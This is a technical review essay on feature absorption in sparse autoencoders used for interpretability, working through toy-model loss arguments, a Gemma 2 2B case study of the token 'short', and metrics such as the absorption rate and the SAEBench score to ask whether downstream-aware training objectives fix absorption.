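# Do downstream-aware training objectives resolve feature absorption and parent–child splitting?

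## Sparse dictionaries, parent and child features, and the question

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model, to break those states down into parts a person can interpret. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computation a trained network carries out. Feature absorption is a fault in SAEs. A part that seems to stand for a general property, such as "this word starts with S", is absent on some words that start with S, because parts specific to those words also carry the general property. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named the fault in *A is for Absorption* (2024) and found it in every language-model SAE they tested.

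One proposed fix for absorption is to change the training objective. An ordinary SAE learns to reproduce the network's internal state, while a downstream-aware SAE learns from what the rest of the network does with that state. Whether this removes absorption depends on which downstream-aware objective is used and on what counts as removing it.

### Activations, features and latents

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it holds a vector for every token, called the token's activation at that layer. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that interpretability researchers often use, each activation has 768 entries. Many SAEs take their input from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its result.

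Single entries of these vectors are hard to interpret because they tend to respond to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more properties than it has dimensions by giving each property a direction and letting the directions overlap a little. On this picture, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, idealised as a direction, and an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present. Nobody has a list of a real language model's features to check this idealisation against.

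An SAE is an attempt to undo the sum. It learns a dictionary of directions, typically many more than the activation has dimensions, under the constraint that only a few may be in use at once. The reason to expect that a few will do, as the primer in *Position* (2025) explains, is that a whole dataset spans very many concepts while one sentence or image contains a handful. For an activation $a$, the SAE computes

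$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The first equation, the encoder, compares $a$ with one row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ for each unit of the dictionary, adds a bias, and applies $\sigma$, typically a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Unit $i$ fires if the result $f_i$ is above zero. In the second equation, the decoder, each unit that fires adds its own column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, scaled by $f_i$, and the total plus a constant is the reconstruction $\hat{a}$. Each learned unit is called a latent. Its encoder weights determine when it fires, and its decoder column is the direction it writes. Because these are separate parameters, a latent can write more than the property it responds to, and absorption depends on this.

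In the simplest recipe, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows in proportion to how strongly each latent fires. Without a further constraint, this penalty would favour tiny values of $f_i$ combined with very long decoder columns. To prevent this, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) fixes every column at length one, while the recipe in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) multiplies each $f_i$ in the penalty by the length of its column. Other SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the $K$ largest latents on each input (the TopK rule). For all of these SAEs, the usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents that fire on one input. Braun and colleagues'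 GPT-2 small dictionaries start with 46,080 latents, 60 for every dimension, and the three SAEs they analyse most closely have an L0 between 27 and 70.

A loss of this kind is a local objective because it depends only on how well the dictionary reconstructs its input activation and on a penalty for density.

Terminology varies across the literature. Many papers, including that of Braun and colleagues, use "feature" both for what the network represents and for what the dictionary learns. Chanin and colleagues reserve "latent" for the learned unit, as do Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. There is good reason to separate the terms, because SAE researchers are trying to establish whether a latent corresponds to one of the network's features, and the vocabulary should not assume that it does.

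### Parents, children and two ways to code them

Chanin and colleagues define two features as a hierarchy when one never occurs without the other. For example, the word "short" always starts with S, but so do many other words, so "starts with S" is the parent and "short" is the child. Absorption is one of several possible outcomes for such a hierarchy in a trained dictionary.

In an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, Chanin and colleagues found two latents for "starts with L", one that fires on lower-case l and one that fires on upper-case L. This is an example of feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary has several specific latents where a smaller one has a single general latent. Chanin and colleagues do not regard splitting as a problem in itself, since both latents are easy to recognise and a user may want the finer distinction. Splitting can even be an improvement,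 as when an opaque latent for "bank" divides into one for investment banks and one for river banks, an example from the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). But it can also lose a general category that the network's behaviour may depend on. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general.

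In feature absorption, a general latent stays in the dictionary but stops firing on some of the inputs its label covers. For example, a latent that seems to mean "starts with S" fires on many words with that initial but not on "short". A latent specific to "short" fires there instead, and its decoder direction contains some of the "starts with S" direction, so the reconstruction does not suffer. The exceptions look arbitrary to anyone who knows the general latent only by its label. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* gives another example, in which a latent for numerical quantities may stop firing on dates and percentages once the dictionary has latents for those.

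A dictionary can also keep the parent and lose the children. *HiPACE* (Zhang, 2026) derives when this gives a lower loss. Suppose that $k$ children of one parent are active together (apple, banana and pear under fruit), that each has a component of size $\alpha$ beyond what the family shares, and that every firing latent adds a penalty of $\lambda$. One latent per child adds a penalty of $k\lambda$ and leaves no error. A single latent for the family adds only $\lambda$ but leaves an error of $\alpha^2$ per child. The family latent therefore gives the lower loss once $\lambda$ exceeds Zhang's threshold of $\alpha^2 k/(k-1)$. No threshold exists when only one child is present, because a latent for that child adds the same penalty as a family latent and is more accurate. Zhang calls this collapse into the family latent "absorption" too, but Chanin and colleagues use the word for cases where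 the child's latent has taken in the parent.

The dispute over training objectives is about the choice between two codes for the same inputs. Both codes have a latent for the parent and a latent for the child.

| Input | Parent-plus-child code | Absorbed code |
|---|---|---|
| A word in S other than "short" | The parent latent fires and writes "starts with S" | The parent latent fires and writes "starts with S" |
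| "short" | Both latents fire, and each writes its own direction | Only the child's latent fires, and it writes "short" plus "starts with S" |
| A word with another initial | Neither latent fires | Neither latent fires |

The two codes reconstruct every input equally well. On "short", the absorbed code uses one latent and the parent-plus-child code uses two, so the absorbed code has a lower sparsity penalty.

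Parent and child are relations between features, and they do not apply directly to latents. *Tree SAE* (2026) finds that latent A must fire whenever latent B does to count as B's parent, but that this condition alone is too weak, because a latent that fires very often would then be the parent of many unrelated latents. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) counts 7,067 absorbing latents across 31 SAEs, none of which lies inside its parent latent, and concludes that absorption is an overlap between two concepts, neither of which contains the other.

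This is less damaging to the parent–child picture than it sounds. In the paper's example, a latent for words starting with "st" fires in place of the latent for words starting with "s". Every "st" word is also an "s" word, so the two properties are clearly child and parent. But absorption stops the parent latent from firing on some of the child latent's inputs, so it would destroy containment if containment means that the parent latent fires wherever the child latent does.

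### What goes wrong for a user

Chanin and colleagues worry about how absorption affects latents used as detectors, for example of biased or deceptive behaviour. People usually interpret a latent by looking at the inputs on which it fires most strongly, which checks its precision. Absorption lowers recall, the share of true cases on which the latent fires, and the missed cases never appear among the top examples. A latent affected by absorption can therefore look flawless as a detector and still miss whole classes of what it is meant to detect.

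Low recall alone does not prove absorption, however, because a latent can miss a case without another latent taking its place. In the SAEs studied in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, the absorption rate hardly correlated with the overall rate of missed tokens (r = 0.15), but it correlated strongly with the rate of misses on which another latent associated with the same letter fired (r = 0.95).

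The other common use of latents is as nodes in a circuit, a subgraph of units that together produce some behaviour. With the parent-plus-child code, a circuit for naming a word's first letter can use one node, "starts with S", for every word that starts with S. With the absorbed code, that latent is not active on "short", so the circuit also needs the latent for "short" and a separate latent for every other absorbed word. Chanin and colleagues warn that describing a behaviour may take many more latents than one would expect. Interventions go wrong for the same reason, because switching off the "starts with S" latent would not remove the information that "short" starts with S.

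### The case for looking downstream

Activations alone provide little evidence for choosing between dictionaries. The child never appears without its parent, so the data contain the parent's direction and the sum of the two directions, but never the child's direction alone. A dictionary with the entries "parent" and "parent plus child" fits these data as well as one with the entries "parent" and "child". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that, in the more extreme case where two features always occur together, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions. A local objective adds the assumption of sparsity, which favours the merged entry in the parent–child case.

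Splitting has a similar weakness, since a finer division of the data is not evidence of finer structure in whatever produced them. Shi and colleagues describe an example by Makelov and co-authors in which the data come from a mixture of two Gaussians in 100 dimensions. Over a wide range of penalty weights, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents achieves a lower combined loss (reconstruction error plus sparsity penalty) than the best dictionary of two latents.

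The network's later layers provide evidence that the activations lack, because their weights read particular directions. If some later component reads "starts with S" in the same way whether the word is "short", "sand" or "silver", then the network uses the initial as a single feature, and a dictionary that merges it into the feature for "short" misdescribes the computation even if it reproduces the activation perfectly. Braun and colleagues raise the more general worry that an SAE may describe patterns in the dataset that the network does not use. Squared error rewards a direction for how much the activations vary along it, which may not match how much the direction matters to the output. Anthropic makes the related point that features both represent the input and act on the output. A local objective takes into account only how they represent the input.

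The strongest hope is that, among dictionaries that reconstruct equally well, a loss that depends on later computation would favour the one that matches the network's own units. Chanin and colleagues name one such method, Anthropic's attribution dictionary learning, as a possible solution to absorption.

Downstream-aware training can resolve absorption and splitting only if the loss depends on which latents produced a vector, not just on the vector itself. The network must also treat parent and child as separate features. Shi and colleagues point out that whether a merged latent is an error depends on what the dictionary was meant to recover. A network may itself merge correlated features, in which case a merged latent describes it correctly.

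Researchers have brought later computation into the loss in three main ways. Braun and colleagues proposed the end-to-end SAE, which learns to keep the network's output distribution the same when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. A transcoder learns to predict a component's output from its input. The component is usually an MLP, the block in each layer that transforms every token's vector separately. Attribution-based objectives estimate how much each latent affects some later quantity, such as the network's prediction loss, and include that estimate in the dictionary's loss.

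None of this guarantees better latents. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) reports the conjecture that transcoders, which must match a whole input–output mapping, learn latents more faithful to the mechanism. It adds that when the true units are unknown, nobody can verify whether the latents are genuine or artefacts of the method.

### What "resolve" could mean

The most demanding reading of "resolve" is strict preference, which means that the total loss, including the sparsity penalty, is lower for the parent-plus-child code than for the absorbed code. An optimiser that can move from the absorbed code to the parent-plus-child code then lowers the loss by doing so.

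Indifference is a weaker result. If the total loss is the same for both codes, the objective no longer favours absorption, but it doesn't favour the alternative either, and the code that a training run ends with will depend on such things as its random starting weights. A tie in the downstream term alone is not enough for indifference, because if an ordinary sparsity penalty remains, it will still favour the absorbed code.

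Finally, absorption might just become rarer in practice. That would help anyone who needs a working detector, whatever the cause. But it would be ambiguous evidence about the objective, because Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in wider SAEs and in sparser ones. A downstream-aware dictionary that is narrower or has a higher L0 could therefore show less absorption for that reason alone. Strict preference and indifference can be checked by calculation on a model with stipulated features, but rarity has to be measured on a trained network. The measurement has to be of absorption itself, because a dictionary whose decoder directions lie further apart may have split fewer features and still have a parent latent that fails to fire on "short".

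## Why a sparsity penalty favours absorption: a model with two features

Chanin and colleagues studied absorption by training SAEs on artificial activations built from features they chose, so they knew the true features.

### An experiment with known features

The experiment used four random directions in a 50-dimensional space, each of length one and at right angles to the others. Each artificial activation was the sum of the directions of the features present. Feature 0 was present on 25% of inputs and each of the other three on 5%. The SAE had four latents, one for each feature, and was trained on 100 million activations with the usual L1 penalty, which penalises the sum of the latent activations, at a weight of 0.00003.

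When the four features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them, with each latent firing for one feature and writing that feature's direction. Chanin and colleagues then restricted feature 1 to inputs that contained feature 0, changing nothing else, so feature 0 became the parent and feature 1 the child. Feature 1 still occurred on 5% of inputs. After training on these data, the parent latent still wrote exactly the parent's direction but no longer fired when the child was present. The child latent wrote the sum of the parent and child directions. The latents for the two independent features were as accurate as before.

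The two runs differed only in how the features co-occurred, so the hierarchy must have caused the absorption. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the same outcome in a larger artificial hierarchy, where an ordinary SAE's parent latent does not fire when its children's latents do.

### The cost of each code

Chanin and colleagues explain the result with a short proof. They define a family of codes that runs continuously from the parent-plus-child code to the absorbed code. Let $u$ be the parent's direction, $c$ the child's direction, and $\delta$ a number between 0 and 1 that sets the degree of absorption. For an activation $a$, the two latents and the reconstruction are

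$$f_{\text{parent}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big((u-\delta c)\cdot a\big), \qquad f_{\text{child}} = \mathrm{ReLU}(c\cdot a),$$

$$\hat{a} = f_{\text{parent}}\,u + f_{\text{child}}\,(c+\delta u).$$

At $\delta = 0$ each latent reads and writes its own feature. As $\delta$ grows, the child's presence suppresses the parent latent more strongly, and the child latent compensates by writing more of the parent's direction.

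Only three kinds of input can occur. If only the parent is present, then $a = u$, the parent latent is 1, the child latent is 0, and the reconstruction is $u$. If both are present, then $a = u + c$, the parent latent is $1-\delta$, the child latent is 1, and the reconstruction is $(1-\delta)u + c + \delta u = u + c$. If neither is present, the input, both latents and the reconstruction are all zero. The reconstruction is therefore exact for every value of $\delta$.

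The sparsity cost does depend on $\delta$. The activations sum to $2-\delta$ on a child input and to 1 when the parent is alone. If $p_{11}$ is the probability of parent and child together and $p_{10}$ the probability of the parent alone, the average cost per input is

$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}.$$

This falls steadily as $\delta$ rises, provided that the child ever occurs. In the experiment $p_{11}$ is 0.05 and $p_{10}$ is 0.20, so the penalty before weighting is 0.30 for the parent-plus-child code and 0.25 for the absorbed code. These are also the average numbers of latents that fire, because every activation is 0 or 1 at both ends of the family. With a penalty weight of 0.00003, the total losses differ by only 1.5 millionths, but both codes have the same reconstruction error, so no term in the loss favours the parent-plus-child code.

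The proof ignores one complication. The child's decoder column, $c + \delta u$, has length $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, and a penalty on activations alone doesn't charge for the extra length. If every column has length one, as in Braun and colleagues' recipe, the child's latent must fire at $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ to write the same vector, and the cost of a child input becomes

$$(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}.$$

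Its slope, $-1 + \delta/\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, is negative for every $\delta$, so absorption still lowers the penalty on each child input, from 2 to about 1.41. Weighting each activation by the length of its column gives the same figures.

| Degree of absorption | Parent latent on a child input | L1 cost per input, as in the proof | L1 cost per input, unit-length columns | Latents firing per input |
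|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\delta = 0$ | 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.30 |
| $\delta = 0.5$ | 0.5 | 0.275 | 0.281 | 0.30 |
| $\delta = 1$ | 0 | 0.250 | 0.271 | 0.25 |

The last column shows how an L0 penalty, which counts firing latents, differs from an L1 penalty. The count stays at 0.30 until the parent latent stops firing on child inputs, so an L0 penalty favours full absorption, but partial absorption does not lower it.

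### Codes outside the family

The proof compares only codes within this one family. Chanin and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion assumes the encoder and decoder take the stated forms. A post on the forum LessWrong, *looking for feature absorption automatically*, constructs another absorbed code, in which the child's latent has $u + c$ as both its encoder and decoder vector. A bias of −1 keeps this latent inactive when only the parent is present. This code also reconstructs every possible input exactly.

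In the two-feature model, no code that reconstructs exactly without a decoder bias has a lower sparsity penalty than the absorbed code, whatever its weights. Any such code needs at least one firing latent whenever the parent is present, so it averages at least 0.25 latents per input. The absorbed code averages exactly 0.25. For an L1 penalty with unit-length decoder columns, the triangle inequality implies that the activations must sum to at least the length of the vector they reconstruct. The absorbed code's activations sum to exactly that length on every input. These results hold even if $u$ and $c$ are not at right angles.

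Training is not guaranteed to find the absorbed code, even though that code has the lowest loss. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini et al., 2025) shows that the reconstruction loss has many spurious partial minima, points where changing only the encoder or only the decoder cannot reduce the loss, although a better dictionary exists. The paper connects absorption to these minima. It proves that if some encoder has one latent that fires for every breed of dog, then another encoder has a separate latent for one of the breeds and a general latent that fires for the rest. This shows that an absorbed pattern is possible, but not that it has a lower loss than the alternative. The comparison of losses explains why the sparsity penalty favours absorption, and the toy experiment confirms that ordinary training reaches the absorbed code, at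 least with four features.

### Partial absorption

In the experiment so far, every feature had a strength of exactly 1 whenever it was present. Chanin and colleagues doubt that this holds in language models, so they repeated the experiment with a variance of 0.1 in the parent's strength. The parent latent now fired weakly on many child inputs instead of not firing at all.

| Strength of parent | Strength of child | Parent latent | Child's latent |
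|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

They call this partial absorption. The figures match a code from the proof's family with unit-length columns and $\delta = 0.78$. In that code, the child latent should fire at $\sqrt{1+0.78^2} = 1.27$. The parent latent should fire at the parent's strength minus 0.78, which is 0.22 at a strength of 1 and 0.12 at 0.9, and it should not fire at 0.75. The proof assumes this family of codes, but training seems to have arrived at one of them.

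Absorption is incomplete here because the child's latent writes parent and child in a fixed proportion, while the parent's strength varies. The parent latent supplies the missing amount. Its activation is never negative, so it cannot subtract any excess, and training therefore favours a child latent that does not write too much of the parent. When both features have strength 1, the activations sum to 1.49, compared with 2 for the parent-plus-child code. A detector that thresholds the parent latent at, say, 0.5 would still miss all the child inputs in the table.

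Absorption also weakens if the child sometimes appears without its parent. When Chanin and colleagues let this happen on 5% of the child's occurrences, the parent latent fired at 0.67 on inputs with both features, which corresponds to a $\delta$ of about 0.3. When the child was alone, its latent fired at 0.95 and added some of the parent's direction to the reconstruction. The absorbed code therefore has a reconstruction error here, which training balances against the sparsity penalty.

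Absorption can disappear when features co-occur less strictly. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained SAEs on two features where the less common one appeared on 20% of the inputs that contained the other and on 10% of the rest. Only 40% of the inputs with the less common feature therefore contained the other as well. An SAE with a latent for each feature learned both correctly. Correlation alone is evidently not enough for absorption, which needs something close to a strict hierarchy.

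### Absorption under a firing budget

TopK SAEs also show absorption, even though they have no sparsity penalty for it to reduce. Chanin and colleagues tested the BatchTopK variant, which keeps the largest activations across a batch of inputs so that an average of $k$ latents fire on each. They used 12 orthogonal features and set $k$ to 2. The parent was present on 40% of inputs, the child on 60% of those, and each of the other ten features on 15% of all inputs. The trained SAE showed a clear absorption pattern for the parent and child. They argue that absorption reduces the number of latents needed for the parent and child, which leaves more for the other features and improves their reconstruction.

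An input contains 0.4 + 0.24 + 1.5 = 2.14 features on average, so the parent-plus-child code needs an average of 2.14 latents per input, which exceeds the budget of 2. The absorbed code uses one fewer latent on each child input, so it needs only 1.90 on average and fits the budget. With a larger budget, both codes would fit and the absorbed code would have no advantage.

### Why fidelity further downstream changes nothing

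The same calculation applies to training objectives that look beyond the activation. Let $D(\hat{a})$ be any measure of fidelity that depends on the reconstruction alone. It could be the squared distance from $a$, the error in a later layer's activation when $\hat{a}$ replaces $a$, or the resulting change in the network's output distribution. For every $\delta$ in the family, $\hat{a}$ equals $a$ on every input, so $D(\hat{a})$ is the same for all of them. The total loss is

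$$D(\hat{a}) + \lambda\,\big[p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}\big],$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty, and only the sparsity term changes with $\delta$. The absorbed code therefore has the lower loss for every positive $\lambda$.

This holds even if the network treats the parent as a separate feature. Suppose a later component reads "starts with S" along $u$ and ignores everything else. On the word "short", it receives one unit of $u$ from the parent latent in the parent-plus-child code and from the latent for "short" in the absorbed code, but its input is the same vector in both cases. The later layers do contain evidence that the parent is a separate feature, as the case for looking downstream assumes, but a fidelity term computed from $\hat{a}$ cannot pass that evidence on to the dictionary.

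Giving the dictionary a different target, as a transcoder does, leaves the problem in place. Suppose that an MLP outputs $y_p$ when the parent is alone and $y_{pc}$ when the child is present too. In both codes the parent latent writes $y_p$. On a child input, the parent-plus-child code adds a latent that writes the difference, $y_{pc} - y_p$, while the absorbed code uses a single latent that writes $y_{pc}$. Both match the MLP's output exactly. The absorbed code uses one latent instead of two, and with unit-length columns its L1 cost is never higher, because

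$$\lVert y_{pc}\rVert \le \lVert y_p\rVert + \lVert y_{pc}-y_p\rVert.$$

Tang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about reconstruction in general. Their conditions for zero loss apply to both SAEs and transcoders. When a dictionary has more latents than there are features, many different solutions meet these conditions, including some that recover no true feature.

A firing budget gives the parent-plus-child code no advantage either. If the budget is too small for the parent-plus-child code, as in the BatchTopK experiment, that code has to leave out something the absorbed code can keep. At best, the omission has no effect on later layers and the two codes tie. So a fidelity term can at most make the loss equal for the two codes, and only if nothing else in the loss penalises the extra latent. A different part of the objective has to give the parent-plus-child code a strictly lower loss.

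### Where the argument can fail

The argument needs exact reconstruction, enough latents for both features, and a sparsity cost that rises with each latent that fires.

Exact reconstruction is an idealisation even in the toy experiment, since an L1 penalty pulls activations below the values that reconstruct best. This effect is too small to change which code has the lower loss. With unit-length columns, each firing latent's activation drops by $\lambda/2$, and the loss on a child input becomes $2\lambda - \lambda^2/2$ for the parent-plus-child code and $\sqrt{2}\lambda - \lambda^2/4$ for the absorbed code. The absorbed code's loss is lower for every $\lambda$ up to 2.34, and the parent latent stops firing once $\lambda$ reaches 2.

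Larger errors can change the outcome. Zhang's threshold, above which one family latent gives a lower loss than a latent per child, exists only because the objective allows some error. TopK SAEs trained on synthetic data switched codes within one step of the predicted firing budget in 12 of 16 settings. Real dictionaries always leave some error, and if two codes leave different errors, a downstream loss may rank them differently than squared error does.

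If the dictionary has too few latents, a different fault appears, which Chanin and colleagues call hedging. They kept the same parent and child frequencies but gave the SAE only one latent. In both the encoder and the decoder, it learned mostly the parent's direction, with about a quarter as much of the child's mixed in. Squared error alone explains this, since the single direction that minimises it at these frequencies has a child-to-parent ratio of 0.24. Raising the sparsity penalty did not help, because the child never appears without the parent, so mixing it in does not make the latent fire more often. Hedging gets worse in narrower SAEs, whereas absorption gets worse in wider ones. Hedging also comes from the reconstruction term, which a downstream fidelity loss replaces, so downstream training might well affect hedging even where it has no effect on absorption. All the SAEs tested on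 Gemma 2 2B, which had between 128 and 65,536 latents, showed some hedging.

The remaining premise is that the objective penalises each firing latent. This premise does not hold for attribution-based penalties, or for a sufficiently high cap on the number of firing latents. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that sufficiently large dictionaries can recover parent and child features together, given suitable training data and sparsity. They minimise squared error over dictionaries that use at most $K$ latents per input, where $K$ is the largest number of true features that one input can contain. Under that cap, using a second latent on a child input adds no penalty. Their proof that the true dictionary is the only efficient one also requires the features to vary in strength relative to one another. The simplest toy experiment does not meet this condition,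 because the parent and child together always add the same vector, $u + c$.

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two text-embedding models, with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents. For hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species, recovery at every level was best at one of the two largest sizes, and some parent features that had faded at intermediate sizes came back. This does not necessarily contradict the finding that wider SAEs absorb more, because the two measurements differ. They count a feature as recovered if a latent matches it closely enough, either in direction or in F1 score, which combines precision and recall. A parent latent can meet that standard even if it misses a handful of absorbed words.

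## The token "short" in Gemma 2 2B: how absorption is found and scored

Testing for absorption outside toy data requires a property that the model represents and that has a known label on every input. Chanin and colleagues used the first letter of a word, which a program can label for the whole vocabulary. Gemma 2 2B names first letters accurately for tokens of any length, although it spells out whole tokens less accurately as they get longer.

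Each prompt lists a few example words with their first letters and asks for the first letter of a new word. The test uses the activation at the new word, a few tokens before the model has to answer. Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe for each letter on these activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that measures how far an activation points along one learned direction. The S probe estimates the "starts with S" direction and shows which words' activations contain it, without using an SAE.

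### A latent for one word

The most detailed case comes from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection of open SAEs trained on Gemma 2. One of these SAEs, trained on the residual stream at layer 3, has about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. Its latent 6510 appears to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. In a prompt with several S words, it fired on all except "short". The error comes from the SAE, since the probe can classify "short" and the model can spell it.

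Latent 1085 fires on "short" instead, and responds only to variants of that word, such as "SHORT". Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fires on "short" about five times as strongly as latent 6510 fires on other S words, so both latents add a similar amount along the probe direction.

A cosine of 0.12 with the parent is compatible with absorption because "short" has many properties besides its first letter. If the rest of what a latent writes is orthogonal to the parent's part and $\ell$ times as long, the cosine is $1/\sqrt{1+\ell^2}$, so a value of 0.12 corresponds to an $\ell$ of about 8.3. In the two-feature model, the fully absorbed child latent writes parent and child in equal amounts, so $\ell = 1$ and the cosine is 0.71.

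A large child also makes absorption save more. With an L1 penalty and unit-length decoder columns, the saving on each child input is

$$1 + \ell - \sqrt{1+\ell^2}.$$

As a fraction of the penalty for firing the parent latent, this saving is 0.59 when parent and child have equal length and 0.94 when $\ell$ is 8.3. For a word with as many other properties as "short", absorption removes almost all of the penalty for including the parent's contribution.

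### What later layers read on "short"

Chanin and colleagues then tested whether the model uses latent 1085's contribution. They inserted the SAE into the model and added back its reconstruction error to keep the model's output unchanged. Next they ablated one latent at a time (set its activation to zero) and measured the change in the model's answer, scored as the logit of the correct letter (the model's raw score for it) minus the average logit of the other 25 letters.

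Ablating latent 1085 had an effect of more than 6 on this measure, while every other latent had an effect well below 0.5. A drop of 6 divides the odds of S against a typical other letter by about 400. Latent 1085 is therefore responsible for the model's answer on "short", but this doesn't yet show whether Gemma gets the first letter from the general "starts with S" direction or from a separate fact it learned about the word "short".

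To decide between these explanations, they removed the component along the probe direction from latent 1085 and repeated the ablation, and the latent no longer had a significant effect. If Gemma had been using a fact tied to the word's identity, the rest of the latent should still have had an effect. Later layers evidently use the general "starts with S" direction on "short" too.

For this word, then, the network does not merge the two features, so the absorbed code misdescribes the network. But this evidence comes from one word in one SAE, and the measure that Chanin and colleagues later applied to hundreds of SAEs does not include the projection test.

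The effect on the answer depends on a component that makes up only 1.4% of the squared length of latent 1085's decoder direction (0.12 squared). The local objective preserved this component here even though squared error gives little weight to components this small, which is the usual argument for training on downstream effects. The SAE writes about as much of it on "short" as on other S words, but through a different latent, so training on a loss computed from the model's output would correct little.

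Absorption becomes a practical problem when a user tries to edit the model. Chanin and colleagues set the latent for a word's true first letter to zero and raised the latent for a random other letter to its usual level. With the best SAEs, at layers 7 to 9, the model often gave the new letter. Results varied widely between words, which the averages don't show. Some edits worked completely and others had no effect. Absorption would produce some of these failures, because setting a latent to zero does nothing if it is already zero, but Chanin and colleagues did not check whether the unaffected words were absorbed ones.

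### The absorption rate

To count such cases across many SAEs, Chanin and colleagues defined the absorption rate. For each letter, the procedure has five steps:

1. Find the main latents. Train a classifier on the SAE's best latent for the letter, then on its best two, and so on. Accept each additional latent that raises the F1 score by more than 0.03.
2. Collect the tokens that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which none of the main latents fires. If there are more than 200, take a random sample of 200.
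3. Estimate the ablation effect of every latent on these tokens. The estimate uses integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients between a baseline input and the actual one.
4. Count a token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and leads the next latent by at least 1.0.
5. Divide the number of absorbed tokens by the number of tokens that the probe correctly identifies as starting with the letter.

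The 0.03 threshold distinguishes feature splitting from absorption. In the SAE with one latent for lower-case l and one for upper-case L, adding the second latent raises the F1 score by about 0.08, while each further latent adds less than 0.01, so the first two count as main latents. If only the first counted, every word on which only the second fires would appear as a miss.

Chanin and colleagues chose all the thresholds by manual inspection, and report similar results for any splitting threshold between 0.01 and 0.05, any cosine threshold between 0 and 0.05, and any lead between 0.5 and 3.0. The cosine threshold is a weak filter, intended mainly to exclude irrelevant latents with little computation. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and about one in nine random directions in that space would pass it. Whether a case is counted therefore depends mostly on the required lead in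 ablation effect. A counted case shows that a single latent has taken over the causal role of the main latents, but it doesn't show that the effect runs through the shared direction, which the projection test did show for "short".

The rate probably underestimates absorption. It misses cases where several latents share the parent's direction, and cases of partial absorption, where the main latent still fires weakly.

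The ablation test also stops working in later layers. Around layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, attention copies the first letter from the word to the end of the prompt, where the model gives its answer. Ablating a latent at the word then has almost no effect, whether or not the SAE has absorbed the letter. Chanin and colleagues therefore report rates only for layers 0 to 17, though they believe absorption continues in later layers.

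### The SAEBench absorption score

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) introduced a benchmark of eight measures for SAEs, including a different measure of absorption. They wanted one that would work at every layer, and they had found cases by manual inspection that the absorption rate missed. In some SAEs, most absorption was partial, involved several absorbing latents, or both.

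Their score replaces ablation with a calculation on the decoder. It uses the same first-letter task and finds the main latents in the same way. For each latent that fires, it then multiplies the activation by the component of the latent's decoder direction along the probe direction. The result is the amount of "starts with S" that the latent writes. If $M$ is the total for the main latents and $A$ the total for the absorbing latents, the score for one token is

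$$\frac{A}{A+M}.$$

A token's score is zero if the main latents supply at least as much of the probe direction as the original activation contains. The final score is the average over all test tokens that the probe classifies correctly. Karvonen and colleagues plot one minus this average, so that higher is better.

In the two-feature model, the score equals the degree of absorption, $\delta$, on every input that contains the child, because the parent latent contributes $1-\delta$ of the parent's direction and the child latent contributes $\delta$. The absorption rate counts an input only if the parent latent does not activate at all.

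| Degree of absorption | Parent latent on a child input | Counted by the absorption rate | SAEBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\delta = 0$ | 1 | No | 0 |
| $\delta = 0.5$ | 0.5 | No | 0.5 |
| $\delta = 0.78$ | 0.22 | No | 0.78 |
| $\delta = 1$ | 0 | Yes, if the child latent's effect leads by 1.0 | 1 |

The two measures agree at the ends of this range. With the toy frequencies, where the child is present on a fifth of the parent's inputs, both give 0 for the parent-plus-child code and 0.2 for the absorbed code. Elsewhere in the range they can differ widely, so a training method that turned complete absorption into partial absorption would greatly reduce the absorption rate but hardly change the SAEBench score.

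The drawback of this greater sensitivity is that, under the published settings, any latent outside the main set counts as absorbing if it writes even slightly along the probe direction. The SAEBench procedure can require an absorbing latent to have a minimum cosine with the probe, require all absorbing latents together to supply a minimum share of the direction, and limit how many latents count. The published settings leave these filters effectively off, with a minimum cosine of −1, a minimum share of 0, and a limit equal to the size of the dictionary.

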